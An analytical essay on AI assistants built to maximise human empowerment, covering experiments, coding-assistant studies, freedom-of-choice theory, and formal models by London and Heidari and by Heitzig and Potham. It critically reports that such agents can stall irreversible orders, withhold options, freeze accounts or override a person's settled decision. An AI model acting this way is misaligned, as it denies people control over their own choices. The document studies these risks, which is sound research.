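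The measure did much better in larger games. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. When the leader's partner cooperated instead of moving at random, the leader's average uncertainty about its next move rose from 19% to 55% of the maximum, and its reward rose from 4% to 94% of the maximum. A helper that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained only to raise that uncertainty did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained to increase the leader's choice shielded it from three pursuers, and it escaped more often than with helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the helpers that shared the leader's reward had too little to learn from, because their main signal came only when a pursuer caught the leader, while the measure of choice changed at every step.

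These games suit the measure. An agent with several escape routes is safer than one in a corner, so agents with more options tend to do better. The passage with the apple is an exception, because the thing the leader wants lies in a place with few options. Success in many such games is therefore little evidence of how the measure would treat someone who wants to enter a convent. The games also don't test what happens to a bystander. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier work on assistants of this kind involved only one assistant and one user, or treated everyone else as an opponent.

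### Comparing two predictions

Random simulation fails when the world has too many possible states to sample. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces it with learned predictions built from successor representations, which describe a state by the states that tend to follow it. One network estimates how likely each later state is, given the current state and the person's action. A second network makes the same estimate without the action as an input. If the first gives a higher probability to what happens later, the action carried information about the future. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first estimate to the second, which on average equals the mutual information in effective empowerment.

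On the grid with two blocks, the new method ended level with that of Du and colleagues but took longer to learn. With more blocks, up to ten, it did considerably better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the place of the person. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

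| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the person's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Method of Du and colleagues | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

In tests with no human participants, the new method beat random behaviour by about 20% to 40%. That is a real improvement, but the two other trained assistants were weak baselines, since random behaviour beat them in the Cramped Room.

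In one episode, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. It had learned to give the cook's choice of pot more effect, whereas an assistant trained only to make soup would probably have added to the fuller pot. Many people would want this from an assistant, even if it meant less soup, and it is the most attractive behaviour in any of these experiments.

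### A coding assistant that stops

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to coding assistants built on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These assistants often start well and then write a function the programmer didn't want, which she has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and then hands control back to the programmer.

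Their method, Empower, starts from finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and decides how much of what follows to use as a training example. A language model estimates the probability of the next i tokens given the text before them, and the method takes the largest i for which

−log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

where η is a threshold. In other words, it takes the longest continuation whose probability stays above 2^−η. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.5, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole run falls from 0.99 to 0.97, then 0.94, then 0.47. With η at 0.32, the run must stay above 0.80, so the training example ends after three tokens. The fourth is where the program could have gone another way, and the programmer gets to write it.

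A programmer's effective empowerment is the information that her next token carries about the later text, which can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. Typing predictable text therefore gives her almost no effective empowerment, so she loses almost none by letting the assistant type it.

In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was a small language model that had gone through the new training, and the other was the original version of the same model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

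| | Empower | Original model, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) preferred Empower. Its acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. But participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the original model, so participants accepted fewer suggestions from the assistant most of them preferred. They also had less to read and clean up with Empower. When asked which assistant's suggestions were more relevant, 61% chose Empower, which could easily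 be due to chance. Ellis and colleagues do not report how many participants solved their problem.

Success rates come only from simulation, where a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With one such programmer, a small model trained with Empower led to correct programs 28.2% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the same model trained on fixed runs of 20 tokens and 17.0% for the model with no extra training. The abstract reports an average gain of 192% over the 20-token baseline. The gain in this pairing is 191%, but no other pairing comes close. Across all six pairings of assistant and programmer, the lowest gain is 31% and the average is about 107%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* keeps the earlier abstract's 78% and 31% figures but drops the 192%.

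The simulation also made stopping early especially valuable. Unlike real programmers, the simulated programmer could not delete or change code that was already in the file, so accepting a single bad suggestion could ruin the program.

### Whether stopping is empowerment

Empower measures how predictable a piece of text is and doesn't calculate what a programmer could do after a suggestion. This approach rests on the assumptions that predictable text is not worth the programmer's time and that unpredictable text involves a decision worth making. Both assumptions are reasonable for code, but neither is always true.

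Whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "sum" is hard to predict and affects every later line that uses the name. The choice therefore carries plenty of information about the future text, but it makes no difference to what the program does. Under the inequality, low uncertainty guarantees low effective empowerment, but effective empowerment can also be low when uncertainty is high. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of the problem for empowerment itself. An assistant that maximises empowerment can choose an interface that gives a person wide influence over details that no goal depends on, even when another interface would let her achieve every goal she might have. In their simulations of random one-step worlds, empowerment and goal-based power tended to rise together, but the same state ranked highest on both only about half the time.

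Predictable text can also matter a great deal. Nearly all programmers may write the same line to delete temporary files, but one who keeps her only copy of something in that folder needs a different line. A model that gives the usual line a 95% chance will complete it for her. The user study used a looser threshold. Ellis and colleagues set η to 4, so a run of tokens qualified as long as its probability stayed above one in sixteen. Ten tokens with a 76% chance each would pass. They chose this setting because participants in a pilot study had liked it. That is a sensible way to choose a setting for a product, but it means the final choice rested on people's preferences, which the method was supposed to do without.

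Preferences are also doubtful evidence of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of the chatbot Claude and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The 14 programmers may still have been right about the assistant they preferred, since one that makes fewer and shorter suggestions is unlikely to take control from anyone. But the study they took part in can't separate the effect of stopping at decisions from the effect of saying less, because the other assistant's suggestions were nearly twice as long. A fairer comparison would be with an assistant that made equally short suggestions but stopped at random.

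Empower seems to be a good proxy in a code editor, largely because the editor limits what the assistant can do. A suggestion does nothing until the programmer presses a key, and she can delete it afterwards. The assistant cannot block her or reverse what she types, whereas the lander's copilot could substitute its own command for the player's. Even a badly wrong estimate of her empowerment could only waste her time or lead her to make a mistake.

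Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that notice when a person's next action is predictable and take it for her. Such agents would lack the editor's protections. Suppose a woman gives money to her brother on the first of every month, and an assistant starts making the payment itself because it can predict her decision with near certainty. This saves her a minute in most months, but in the month when she has decided to stop, the assistant sends the money anyway and she has to ask for it back. Even when the prediction is right, she is in something like the position of Sen's Natasha, who is forced to do what she would have done anyway. By the measure Empower relies on, she has lost almost nothing, because her decision was so easy to predict.

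## Which options should count

Empowerment rises with the number of different states a person can bring about, whatever those states are like. An agent that maximises it therefore relies on the assumption that more options mean more freedom. Economists examined this assumption fifteen years before the first paper on empowerment. A person's opportunity set is everything she could choose on some occasion, and economists ask which of two sets offers her more freedom.

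### The counting theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms, or conditions that a ranking has to meet:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, since neither leaves the person anything to choose.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared one, doesn't change how they rank against each other.

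They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They proved that the only ranking that meets all these conditions is by the number of options in each set, with larger sets ranked higher.

Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, give a proof that we can illustrate with four rooms. The library alone offers as much freedom as the kitchen alone, so if we add the garden to both, library and garden must equal kitchen and garden. Likewise, the garden alone equals the workshop alone, so if we add the kitchen to both, garden and kitchen must equal workshop and kitchen. Library and garden therefore equal workshop and kitchen, although the two pairs share no room, and the same reasoning makes all pairs equal. Library and garden also offer more freedom than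 the library alone, so adding the kitchen to both sides shows that three rooms offer more than two.

When each action has one certain result, empowerment ranks sets of options exactly as counting the options does. The simplest measure that Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their helper does the same, so objections to counting options apply to both measures.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms in turn to find out which one matters most. He first required only that adding a second option never reduces freedom. Two rankings then satisfy the axioms, counting and a trivial one that rates every set as equal. He next dropped the requirement that removing a shared option preserves the ranking. This also allows capped counts. With a cap of three, for example, a fourth option adds nothing. But every ranking that satisfies the remaining axioms still depends only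 on the number of options. Foster concludes that the crucial axiom is the one that treats all sets with only one option as equal. An agent that maximised a count capped at three could stop once a person had three options, but it would treat any three options as equally good.

### Near-copies

Pattanaik and Xu thought their result too naive to accept, and blamed the axiom about adding the same option to two sets. Van Hees (2004) repeats their example in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. Under their axioms, someone who can travel only by train has as much freedom as someone who can travel only by blue car. If we then offer both a red car, they still have equal freedom under the axioms, although the first can now choose between a train and a car, and the second only between a blue car and a red one.

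Splitting one option into near-copies can raise the score as far as we like. A person who can take a train or a car has two options, or 1 bit of empowerment if each choice works reliably. If the car comes in seven colours and designers count each colour as a different outcome, she has eight options, or 3 bits. An assistant would have to find her six more kinds of transport to add the same 2 bits through real variety. Paint costs less, so an assistant with a limited budget would add colours instead. Goal-based power has the same weakness if designers list arriving in a red car and in a blue one as separate goals.

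One fix is to sort the options into groups of similar ones and count the groups, so that the seven cars count once. But van Hees objects that this treats all differences between groups as equally large, so a choice between a blue train and a red bus offers as much freedom as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine. Other economists have measured how far apart the options are. If freedom of speech were measured by the distance between the furthest left and furthest right opinions that people may express, a country that permitted only the two extremes would have as much of it as one that permitted everything, and more than one that banned only the far right.

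Van Hees tried to make the value of an extra option depend on its distance from the options already in the set, and ran into contradictions. His example of evenly spaced options is a holiday in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks. An option's distance from a set is its distance from the set's nearest member. If two sets offer equal freedom, adding the same option to both should add more freedom to the set it is further from. If one set already offers more freedom, it should still offer more after both gain an option that is at least as far from it as from the other set.

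Someone whose only option is a one-week holiday has as much freedom as someone whose only option is a four-week holiday. If we give both people a three-week holiday as a second option, it is two weeks from the first person's original option and one week from the second's, so the choice of one or three weeks offers more freedom than the choice of three or four. If we then add a two-week holiday, it is one week from the nearest holiday in both sets, so one, two or three weeks offer more freedom than two, three or four. But if we add the two-week holiday before the three-week one, the same reasoning gives the opposite result. Measuring from the furthest member of the set also leads to a contradiction.

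These results don't rule out every measure of diversity, and van Hees points to others that work from different assumptions. But they do mean a designer can't fix the count just by telling the agent to prefer options that differ. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and the natural way to do that is to ask what people care about.

### Hopping home

Sen attacked the axiom that treats all single options as equal. In a passage that Barberà and colleagues quote, he imagines wanting to walk home from the office. In one case he is only allowed to hop home on one leg, and in the other he is only allowed to walk. Each case leaves him one option, but Sen thought it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when he has to hop. The objection also applies to larger sets, since counting options rates a choice among three terrible jobs as equal to a choice among three good ones. It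 also affects the axiom that two options give more freedom than one, because permission to hop adds little or nothing to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

Judging a set of options only by the one its owner likes best gives the other options no value. Foster describes a graduate named Jill whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. If only the best option counts, she loses nothing when society closes every other profession to her. Her other options matter more if she might change her mind. Foster therefore considers a ranking that places one set at least as high as another only if it is at least as good under every preference Jill might turn out to have. This leaves many pairs of sets unranked. For example, a set containing only engineering can't be ranked against one containing only teaching if Jill might end up preferring either occupation.

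The economist Kenneth Arrow filled such gaps by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging how well Jill would do, much as assistants average over a person's possible goals. But Foster notes that if every possible ordering of the options is equally likely, Arrow's method can give the same result as counting the options. The theorem of Myers and colleagues relies on a similar even spread of goals. Designers who want to avoid guessing what people want can therefore end up assuming that people are as likely to want to hop as to walk.

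Jones and Sugden looked for a middle way, using the preferences that reasonable people might have in the person's position. Under their rule, an extra option adds freedom if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything else in the set, and adds nothing otherwise. This rule also conflicts with the idea that all single options offer equal freedom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to hopping then increases freedom, so having both options offers more freedom than hopping alone. Hopping alone offers the same freedom as walking alone, because neither gives the person a choice. But walking alone offers the same freedom as having both, because no reasonable person would prefer to hop. These comparisons lead to a contradiction, because together they imply that having both options offers more freedom than having both options.

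Dropping the rule that all single options count equally removes this contradiction, but it also means dropping the idea that a person with only one option has no choice, however good that option is. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* sets out five conditions that seem to follow from valuing free choice for its own sake, then gives a counter-example to holding all five together. Two of the conditions are that a single option offers no valuable freedom of choice and that adding an option never makes the freedom of choice less valuable. The measures clash partly because people want several things from freedom, including good results and a real decision to make, and a single ranking cannot always reflect them all.

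### Freedom whatever it is for

Defenders of counting can accept that walking home is better than hopping home. Van Hees holds that preferences affect how valuable a person's freedom is but not how much of it she has. On this view, Sen has shown that permission to walk home is more valuable than permission to hop home, but both still count as the same amount of freedom.

The philosopher Ian Carter adds that the amount of freedom matters in its own right. *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* (Intropi, 2025) explains Carter's distinction between the specific and non-specific value of a freedom. A freedom has *specific* value because of what it allows, such as travelling abroad or eating well, and *non-specific* value simply because it is a freedom. Carter gives the example of a prisoner on the day of release, who is glad to be free and not only glad to be able to do particular things.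 He also argues that because people can't fully predict what they will want, they are better off with more freedom than with less, even if they can't say what the extra freedom is for.

Carter's argument from ignorance is a good reason to keep an assistant from removing options merely because it sees no use for them. It gives much less support to adding near-copies, since a seventh colour of car helps only someone who comes to want that colour. It also doesn't imply that anyone should maximise the quantity of freedom. If three terrible jobs offer as much freedom as three good ones, freedom in this sense is only one of the things that matter, and an agent that maximised it alone would have no reason to prefer the good jobs.

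Intropi gives a different reason to keep bad options open. He starts from a view on which something improves a person's life only if it is objectively good and the person endorses it. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that people are less likely to endorse what others force on them, and Intropi extends her point to cases where others have removed the alternatives. Someone whose relatives lock her in a room to make her attend the family's Christmas gathering may come to despise the occasion, though she would have gone gladly. So the freedom to damage one's own wellbeing usually has some value. But the claim is about psychology and has exceptions. Most people would still endorse being alive even if they were unable to end their lives, so this argument doesn't show that every freedom is valuable.

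Intropi therefore adds that people's choices are better evidence of what they endorse when they had alternatives. If a person exercises every morning when she could have stayed in bed watching television, an observer has some reason to think that she endorses exercising. If she couldn't have stayed in bed, her exercise is much weaker evidence. Intropi is writing about the state, but the argument applies equally to an AI assistant that learns what people want from what they do. If the assistant removed options it thought were bad for them, it would also remove evidence that could show it was wrong.

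### The ten central capabilities

The capability approach instead focuses on the options people have reason to value. Ratti and Graves (2025) argue that expanding capabilities doesn't always help people flourish, and give the capability to become a hitman as an example. That capability conflicts with flourishing, unlike hopping, which is merely useless to someone who can walk. An agent that counted both as gains could raise its score by teaching people to kill.

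Nussbaum names ten central capabilities that every person has a right to:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

She says governments must secure each of these ten for everyone up to a threshold, below which a life is not worthy of human dignity, but she doesn't ask governments to maximise them. Ratti and Graves read her list as open to additions but not removals, and say it is unclear where the thresholds lie. Unclear thresholds are a serious problem for an AI designer, since "enough play" is no easier to define for a machine than "harm" was in Asimov's laws.

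People also disagree about who may draw up such a list. Sen accepts that people need lists for particular purposes, but he has declined to endorse a fixed one because he objects to theorists settling on one for every society without public discussion. Nussbaum thinks a theory of justice has to say what governments owe people, and offers her list as open to revision. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns has proposed rules for making lists rather than a list. Under her rules, whoever draws one up should state it openly, defend the method behind it, fit it to its purpose, and write down what would ideally be on it before cutting it to what they can measure. A company that builds one assistant for people in many countries is in the position that worried Sen. Following Robeyns's rules would at least let its users see what the company had chosen for them.

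### From resources to life plans

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) turns these ideas into a mathematical model of when an AI system benefits a person and when it wrongs her. The model starts with resources, written x, which include money, housing, information and any AI system the person can get. She can exchange some resources for others, and X is the set of all bundles she could end up with.

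The conversion factors in the model are her own characteristics, c, such as strong legs or the ability to read, and social conditions, s, such as whether buses run to the library. What she achieves also depends on how she uses what she has. The model represents a way of using resources as a function f, which gives

b = f(x; s, c)

Here b is a whole bundle of functionings. At the moment of choice, she can select x and f but not c and s. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all bundles b she could achieve with some available x and f.

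London and Heidari derive two further sets from Q. For the first, Q*, they rate each b on a list of basic capabilities, such as Nussbaum's ten, and set a minimum for each capability. A minimum may be adjusted for a severe disability, but not for how rich the person is or which society she lives in. Q* contains every b in Q that meets all the minimums, and they call it her *real* freedom.

The other set, M(Q, v), depends on her own values. The function v scores each life plan b on each of her life goals, without adding the scores together. One plan beats another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. M(Q, v) contains every plan in Q that no other plan in Q beats. These are her best available plans, and in the model she chooses among them.

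Suppose a 78-year-old woman lives alone, and her two main goals are privacy and company. The table gives invented scores out of ten for four ways she could live. To keep the example short, it includes only one basic capability, health, which must score at least 3.

| Way of living | Health | Privacy | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own house | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Her sister's house | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| A care home | 8 | 3 | 6 |
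| A remote cottage | 2 | 10 | 3 |

All four are in Q. The cottage is not in Q* because it is too far from a doctor. The care home is in Q* but not in M, because her sister's house gives her more privacy and more company. Her best life plans are her own house, her sister's house and the cottage. The model deliberately allows the cottage to be one of them, even though it is below the minimum for health. London and Heidari distinguish a person who chooses to live below a minimum from one who has no alternative, and regard only the second case as a failure that society must put right.

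### A monitor in the house

In the model, an AI system interacts with this woman if it changes her resources, her characteristics or her social conditions. London and Heidari give two necessary conditions for the interaction to be permissible. First, Q* must not become empty, which means she must keep at least one way of living that meets every minimum. Second, for every plan in M, she must still have an option that is at least as good for each of her goals.

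London and Heidari discuss an older adult whose family installs a device that watches her and reports to them. Suppose the woman's daughter installs one that her mother can't switch off. Help arrives quickly if the mother falls, so the health score of living in her own house rises from 5 to 7, but the privacy score drops from 9 to 5. The device also plays music and reads the news aloud, which adds many small options, and an agent that counted them would record a gain.

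The first condition holds, since three ways of living still meet the minimum for health. The second fails because no option now matches both the 9 for privacy and the 4 for company that she had in her own house. The cottage has more privacy but less company, and her sister's house has more company but less privacy. The device is therefore impermissible, even though she is safer and has more options than before.

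Now suppose she buys an alarm pendant that does nothing until she presses it. She can leave it in a drawer, so she loses none of her earlier options. If she wears it, she feels safe enough to go out at night, and living in her own house scores 9 for privacy and 6 for company. The pendant meets both conditions. It also gives her something better than one of her best plans without making the others worse. That is one of two sufficient conditions for what London and Heidari call meaningful benefit. The other is an improvement in Q*, judged by the basic capabilities instead of her own goals.

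Any other improvement in Q is only a weak benefit. A speaker that saves someone the trouble of reaching for her phone lets her do something new, but for most people it doesn't affect a basic capability or a life goal. Seven colours of car would be a weak benefit at most. The model can therefore deal with near-copies and hopping without measuring the distance between options.

The formal version of the condition about Q* has a flaw. London and Heidari write that the most important benefits lift someone above a minimum she could not reach before. But their formula requires an improvement on an option already in Q*, and every option in Q* already meets every minimum. If someone starts with no acceptable way of living, Q* is empty and there is nothing to improve on, so the formula would not count lifting her above the minimum as this kind of benefit. The intended meaning is clear enough, but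 a machine that followed the formula literally would overlook the people who need help most.

### When the daughter may intervene

The model allows some paternalism. London and Heidari adapt an example in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but absent-mindedly boards the downtown train, and the other pulls him off. They hold that paternalism towards a competent adult is justified only when all four of these conditions hold:

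- The person who intervenes knows what the other would choose, given that person's own considered values.
- The other person is ignorant of a fact that would change the choice.
- There is no way to tell the other person in time.
- The burden of the intervention does not outweigh the risk that it averts.

If any condition fails, the paternalism is unjustified. The friend may grab an arm but may not injure the traveller or stop the train. The daughter's use of the monitoring device fails several conditions. Her mother knows about the risk of falling and prefers privacy, and they have plenty of time to discuss it. The daughter has replaced her mother's ranking of safety and privacy with her own. Getting her mother's consent by threatening to stop helping her would also be coercion, and hiding how much the device records would be deception.

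London and Heidari accept some paternalistic machines. A car may brake when its driver is distracted, and a person may install software that stops her from sending messages when drunk. She chooses this second restriction herself, and it is limited in time and extent. They warn against reading this as advice to build paternalistic AI, because estimates of what someone values are often wrong.

The four conditions require ignorance, so they rule out hard paternalism. They also rule out soft paternalism whenever a warning would be enough. This seems stricter than London and Heidari intend. They say that society can reasonably prohibit activities as dangerous as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if the prohibition meets the tests for justified paternalism. But an experienced climber who knows the risks and has built her life around such climbs is not ignorant of anything relevant,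 so a ban for her own good fails the second test. Stopping the woman from moving to her cottage fails it for the same reason. Unless these bans are wrong, the model needs another justification for them.

### Floors instead of a maximum

An agent can satisfy the two necessary conditions by leaving a person alone. Meaningful benefit is praiseworthy, but the model doesn't require an AI system to maximise it. No gain in the woman's health, however large, can make up for the loss of a life plan she has reason to prefer. Maximising a total would allow that exchange if the health gain were large enough.

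It would also be hard to use the model as an objective to maximise, because v keeps privacy and company separate and gives no rate for trading one against the other. London and Heidari chose this form partly because they reject the assumption that every part of a person's life can be placed on a single scale. The model is meant to give engineers and ethicists a common vocabulary. They say they do not currently intend anyone to implement it and automate compliance with it, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems if somebody tries.

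The floors don't protect much by themselves. The first condition would allow an agent to remove nearly everything from Q* as long as one acceptable life remained. The second condition does protect the woman's house, but an agent can't apply it without knowing her values, and empowerment was meant to avoid the need for that knowledge.

Berlin's worry about people who claim to speak for somebody's higher self also applies to this model. The function v represents the woman's considered values, and London and Heidari treat a momentous choice that departs from them as a breakdown in her agency. An assistant that judged her investment in her friend's restaurant to be a mistake could call it a passing enthusiasm and present its own estimate of v as what she really wants. The requirement of ignorance offers some protection, but only if the assistant can't count her disagreement with its forecast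 as ignorance.

Finally, the model describes a person's freedom only at the time of the interaction. The investment may be among the woman's best plans this year but leave her unable to pay for food next year. If we consider only this year, freezing her account is impermissible because it removes a plan that nothing else replaces. If we consider both years, her plans become two-year plans, and under the model we still compare them by her values. London and Heidari recognise that the choice of time span is an ethical question, and they leave it open.

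## How a capability-maximising agent treats a person's orders

Suppose a woman orders her assistant to transfer her savings to her friend's restaurant. An assistant built to carry out orders makes the transfer, but one that maximises her power has to calculate whether making, delaying or preventing it gives the highest score. Heitzig and Potham (2026) worked through several such calculations in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, for an agent that maximises goal-based power.

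This measure assigns each goal that a person might have a score C, which is her chance of reaching it, reduced by a discount factor for every step she has to wait. Her power in bits is log₂ of the sum of the squared scores, so someone who can reach any one of four goals immediately and with certainty has 2 bits. The agent has its own discount factor, which sets how much it values her power at later moments and so gives it a reason to keep her options open.

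All these results come from toy models with a handful of states. Heitzig and Potham give what they call somewhat informal proofs for confirmation, commitments and the pause button, and conjecture most of the rest. They also ran a small experiment with a simulated person behind a locked door, which they describe in the paper's earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). The agent learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside in all five training runs, but nobody gave it an order.

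### Asking for confirmation

People sometimes give the wrong order by mistake. In the confirmation model, a person wants the agent to do either task A or task B, and each time she speaks there is a chance ε that she names the wrong one. The agent decides in advance how many times, k, she has to state the order. If she names the same task k times running, the agent does it and the model ends. If she contradicts herself, they start again. With γ for her discount factor, her score for the task she wants is

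C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏq)

where q = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ is the chance that a round contains a contradiction. With an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99, the results are:

| Times she states the order | Score C | Chance that the agent does the wrong task | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% | 1 step |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% | 2.4 steps |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.1% | 4.1 steps |

The score is highest when she states the order twice, so the agent asks for one confirmation. Each step of waiting lowers the score by about 1%. The first confirmation adds 1.4 steps on average and prevents nearly nine mistakes in a hundred. A second would add another 1.7 steps and prevent only about one more, so it would lower the score.

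As a person's error rate rises, the agent may ask for more confirmations and then for fewer. By the same formula, it obeys at once if she errs 1% of the time and asks for two confirmations if she errs 30% of the time. At 49% it obeys at once again, because a confirmation from her is then little better than a coin toss.

Small changes to the model also change the number of confirmations. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version doesn't discount the first round, and with the same error rate and discount factor it gives two. The exact number therefore means little, but the reasoning is sensible, and computer programs have long asked people to confirm before deleting a file. A confirmation causes a short delay but leaves the decision with the person. Heitzig and Potham point out that an agent that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for the person's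 mistakes.

In the model, the agent must obey the person after the last confirmation, so the proof doesn't show that it will obey. The model also sets the agent's own discount factor to 0, so the agent ignores the person's power at every later moment.

### Delay by an agent that looks ahead

Heitzig and Potham give another reason for the agent to ask again. If an order is irreversible, carrying it out ends the person's ability to choose otherwise, so delaying lets her keep that choice for longer. They add that the agent will eventually obey, since a person whose orders never take effect can't reach her goals. They argue for both points informally, without a proof.

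A simple illustration gives an idea of how long "eventually" might be. It adds up bits over time, which is not how Heitzig and Potham combine them. A woman can choose one of four outcomes, and choosing ends all further choice, so she has 0 bits from then on. Once she has given her order, the agent obeys with probability p at each step. If her discount factor is 0.99, her score for the outcome she wants is

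C = 0.99p / (1 − 0.99(1 − p))

and her power while she waits is 2 + 2 log₂ C. The last column adds up her power over time, using 0.99 as the agent's discount factor too.

| Chance of obeying at each step | Average wait | Her power while waiting | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | 1.97 bits | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 1.72 bits | 15.8 |
| 0.027 | 37 steps | 1.08 bits | 29.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | about 0 bits | −0.7 |

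The agent gets its highest total by making the person wait an average of 37 steps before it obeys her order. A longer wait gives her less power at each moment, but she keeps that power for more moments. The agent eventually obeys because, if it never did, her power while waiting would fall far below zero.

These totals apply when the agent fixes p in advance. If it decides afresh at each step, she waits even longer. Obeying now would leave her with 0 bits for good, so waiting another step scores higher as long as her power while waiting is above 0. The agent settles where that power has dropped to 0, which means an average wait of about 99 steps. But Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy some possible goal. If "nothing decided yet" counts as a fifth goal, her power while waiting can't fall below 0, so obeying never scores higher than waiting.

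Whether the agent stalls at all depends on what follows the choice. Heitzig and Potham's own aggregate gives every moment a negative score, which gets closer to 0 as people gain power. It has two settings for aversion to inequality, one for inequality between people and one for inequality over time. With one person and both settings at 1, the score is −1 when she has 0 bits and −0.25 when she has 2. The agent adds these scores up over time, so what it does depends on the rest of her life:

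- If the model ends when the agent acts, obeying puts a stop to the negative scores, and the agent obeys at once.
- If she lives on with no further choice, a score of −1 at every later step adds up to −100, and the agent stalls.
- If she always has another choice among four outcomes, waiting gains nothing, and the agent obeys at once.

The confirmation model ends when the agent acts, so foresight should lead to fewer confirmations. Heitzig and Potham wrote in 2025 that it would lead to more. Their claim fits a person who has to live with the result.

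Such an agent would carry out ordinary orders quickly but delay those that close off options. Booking a table for dinner leaves the woman about as able as before, so the assistant books it. Entering a convent or investing all her savings would leave her with fewer options, so the assistant has a reason to put it off, much as the lander's copilot had a reason to hover. People have often thought longest about decisions like these. If the assistant delays long enough, it blocks the decision without ever refusing.

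### Binding commitments

An assistant is more useful to someone who knows how it will respond. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with an agent that has two unlabelled buttons and a person who wants either task A or task B, but the agent doesn't know which. If the agent just does A, only one outcome is possible and she has 0 bits of power. If it binds itself to do A when she presses one button and B when she presses the other, and she never presses the wrong one, she has 1 bit. If it plans the same responses but keeps them secret, she has to guess, so she has a 50% chance of getting the task she wants and her power is −1 bit. The agent therefore scores highest by labelling the buttons and binding itself to the labels.

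This result depends on how reliable she is. If she presses the right button with probability c, her power is log₂(2c²), which is above 0 only if c is above about 71%. If she makes more mistakes than that, the agent raises her power by choosing a task itself instead of waiting for her to press a button. She then gets no chance to give orders, even though the agent doesn't know what she wants.

Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that if an agent always takes the highest-scoring action, committing itself to what it would have done anyway can't reduce a perfectly rational person's power, and will usually increase it. The agent's behaviour stays the same, but the person now knows what to expect, so she does at least as well at each of her goals, and her power rises with each goal's score. The proof also assumes that she doesn't care whether the agent commits itself. In the 2025 version, the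 modelled person expects the worst action that the agent hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the agent a reason to commit, not because it is realistic.

An agent may bind itself to a policy other than obeying a person's orders, because it gains by announcing whatever policy maximises her power. If that policy is to freeze her account whenever she tries to invest, the agent has a reason to tell her in advance, because she is better off if she can move her money to another bank first. In the stalling illustration, an agent that could bind itself would promise an average wait of 37 steps. That is sooner than the 99 steps she would otherwise face, but much later than she asked.

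The agent may also influence which orders she can give. Heitzig and Potham sketch an agent that has only a few buttons. It sorts her possible goals into groups and labels each button with the policy that best serves one group. Someone with an unusual goal may find that no button helps much with it.

### Withholding the means of self-harm

In another of Heitzig and Potham's models, the agent can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. She can reach 100 goals while awake, but only one, staying alive, in a coma. Having the pill adds at most one more goal, the coma itself. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it at each step is below about one in a million.

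The limit is strict because the pill adds only 0.014 bits to her power, while a coma would permanently remove 6.6 bits. It gets stricter as she becomes more capable. If she could reach only ten goals while awake, the agent would accept a risk of about one in 10,000. These figures come from one toy model. For harmful means in general, Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that the agent will provide them if it expects the person most probably won't harm herself.

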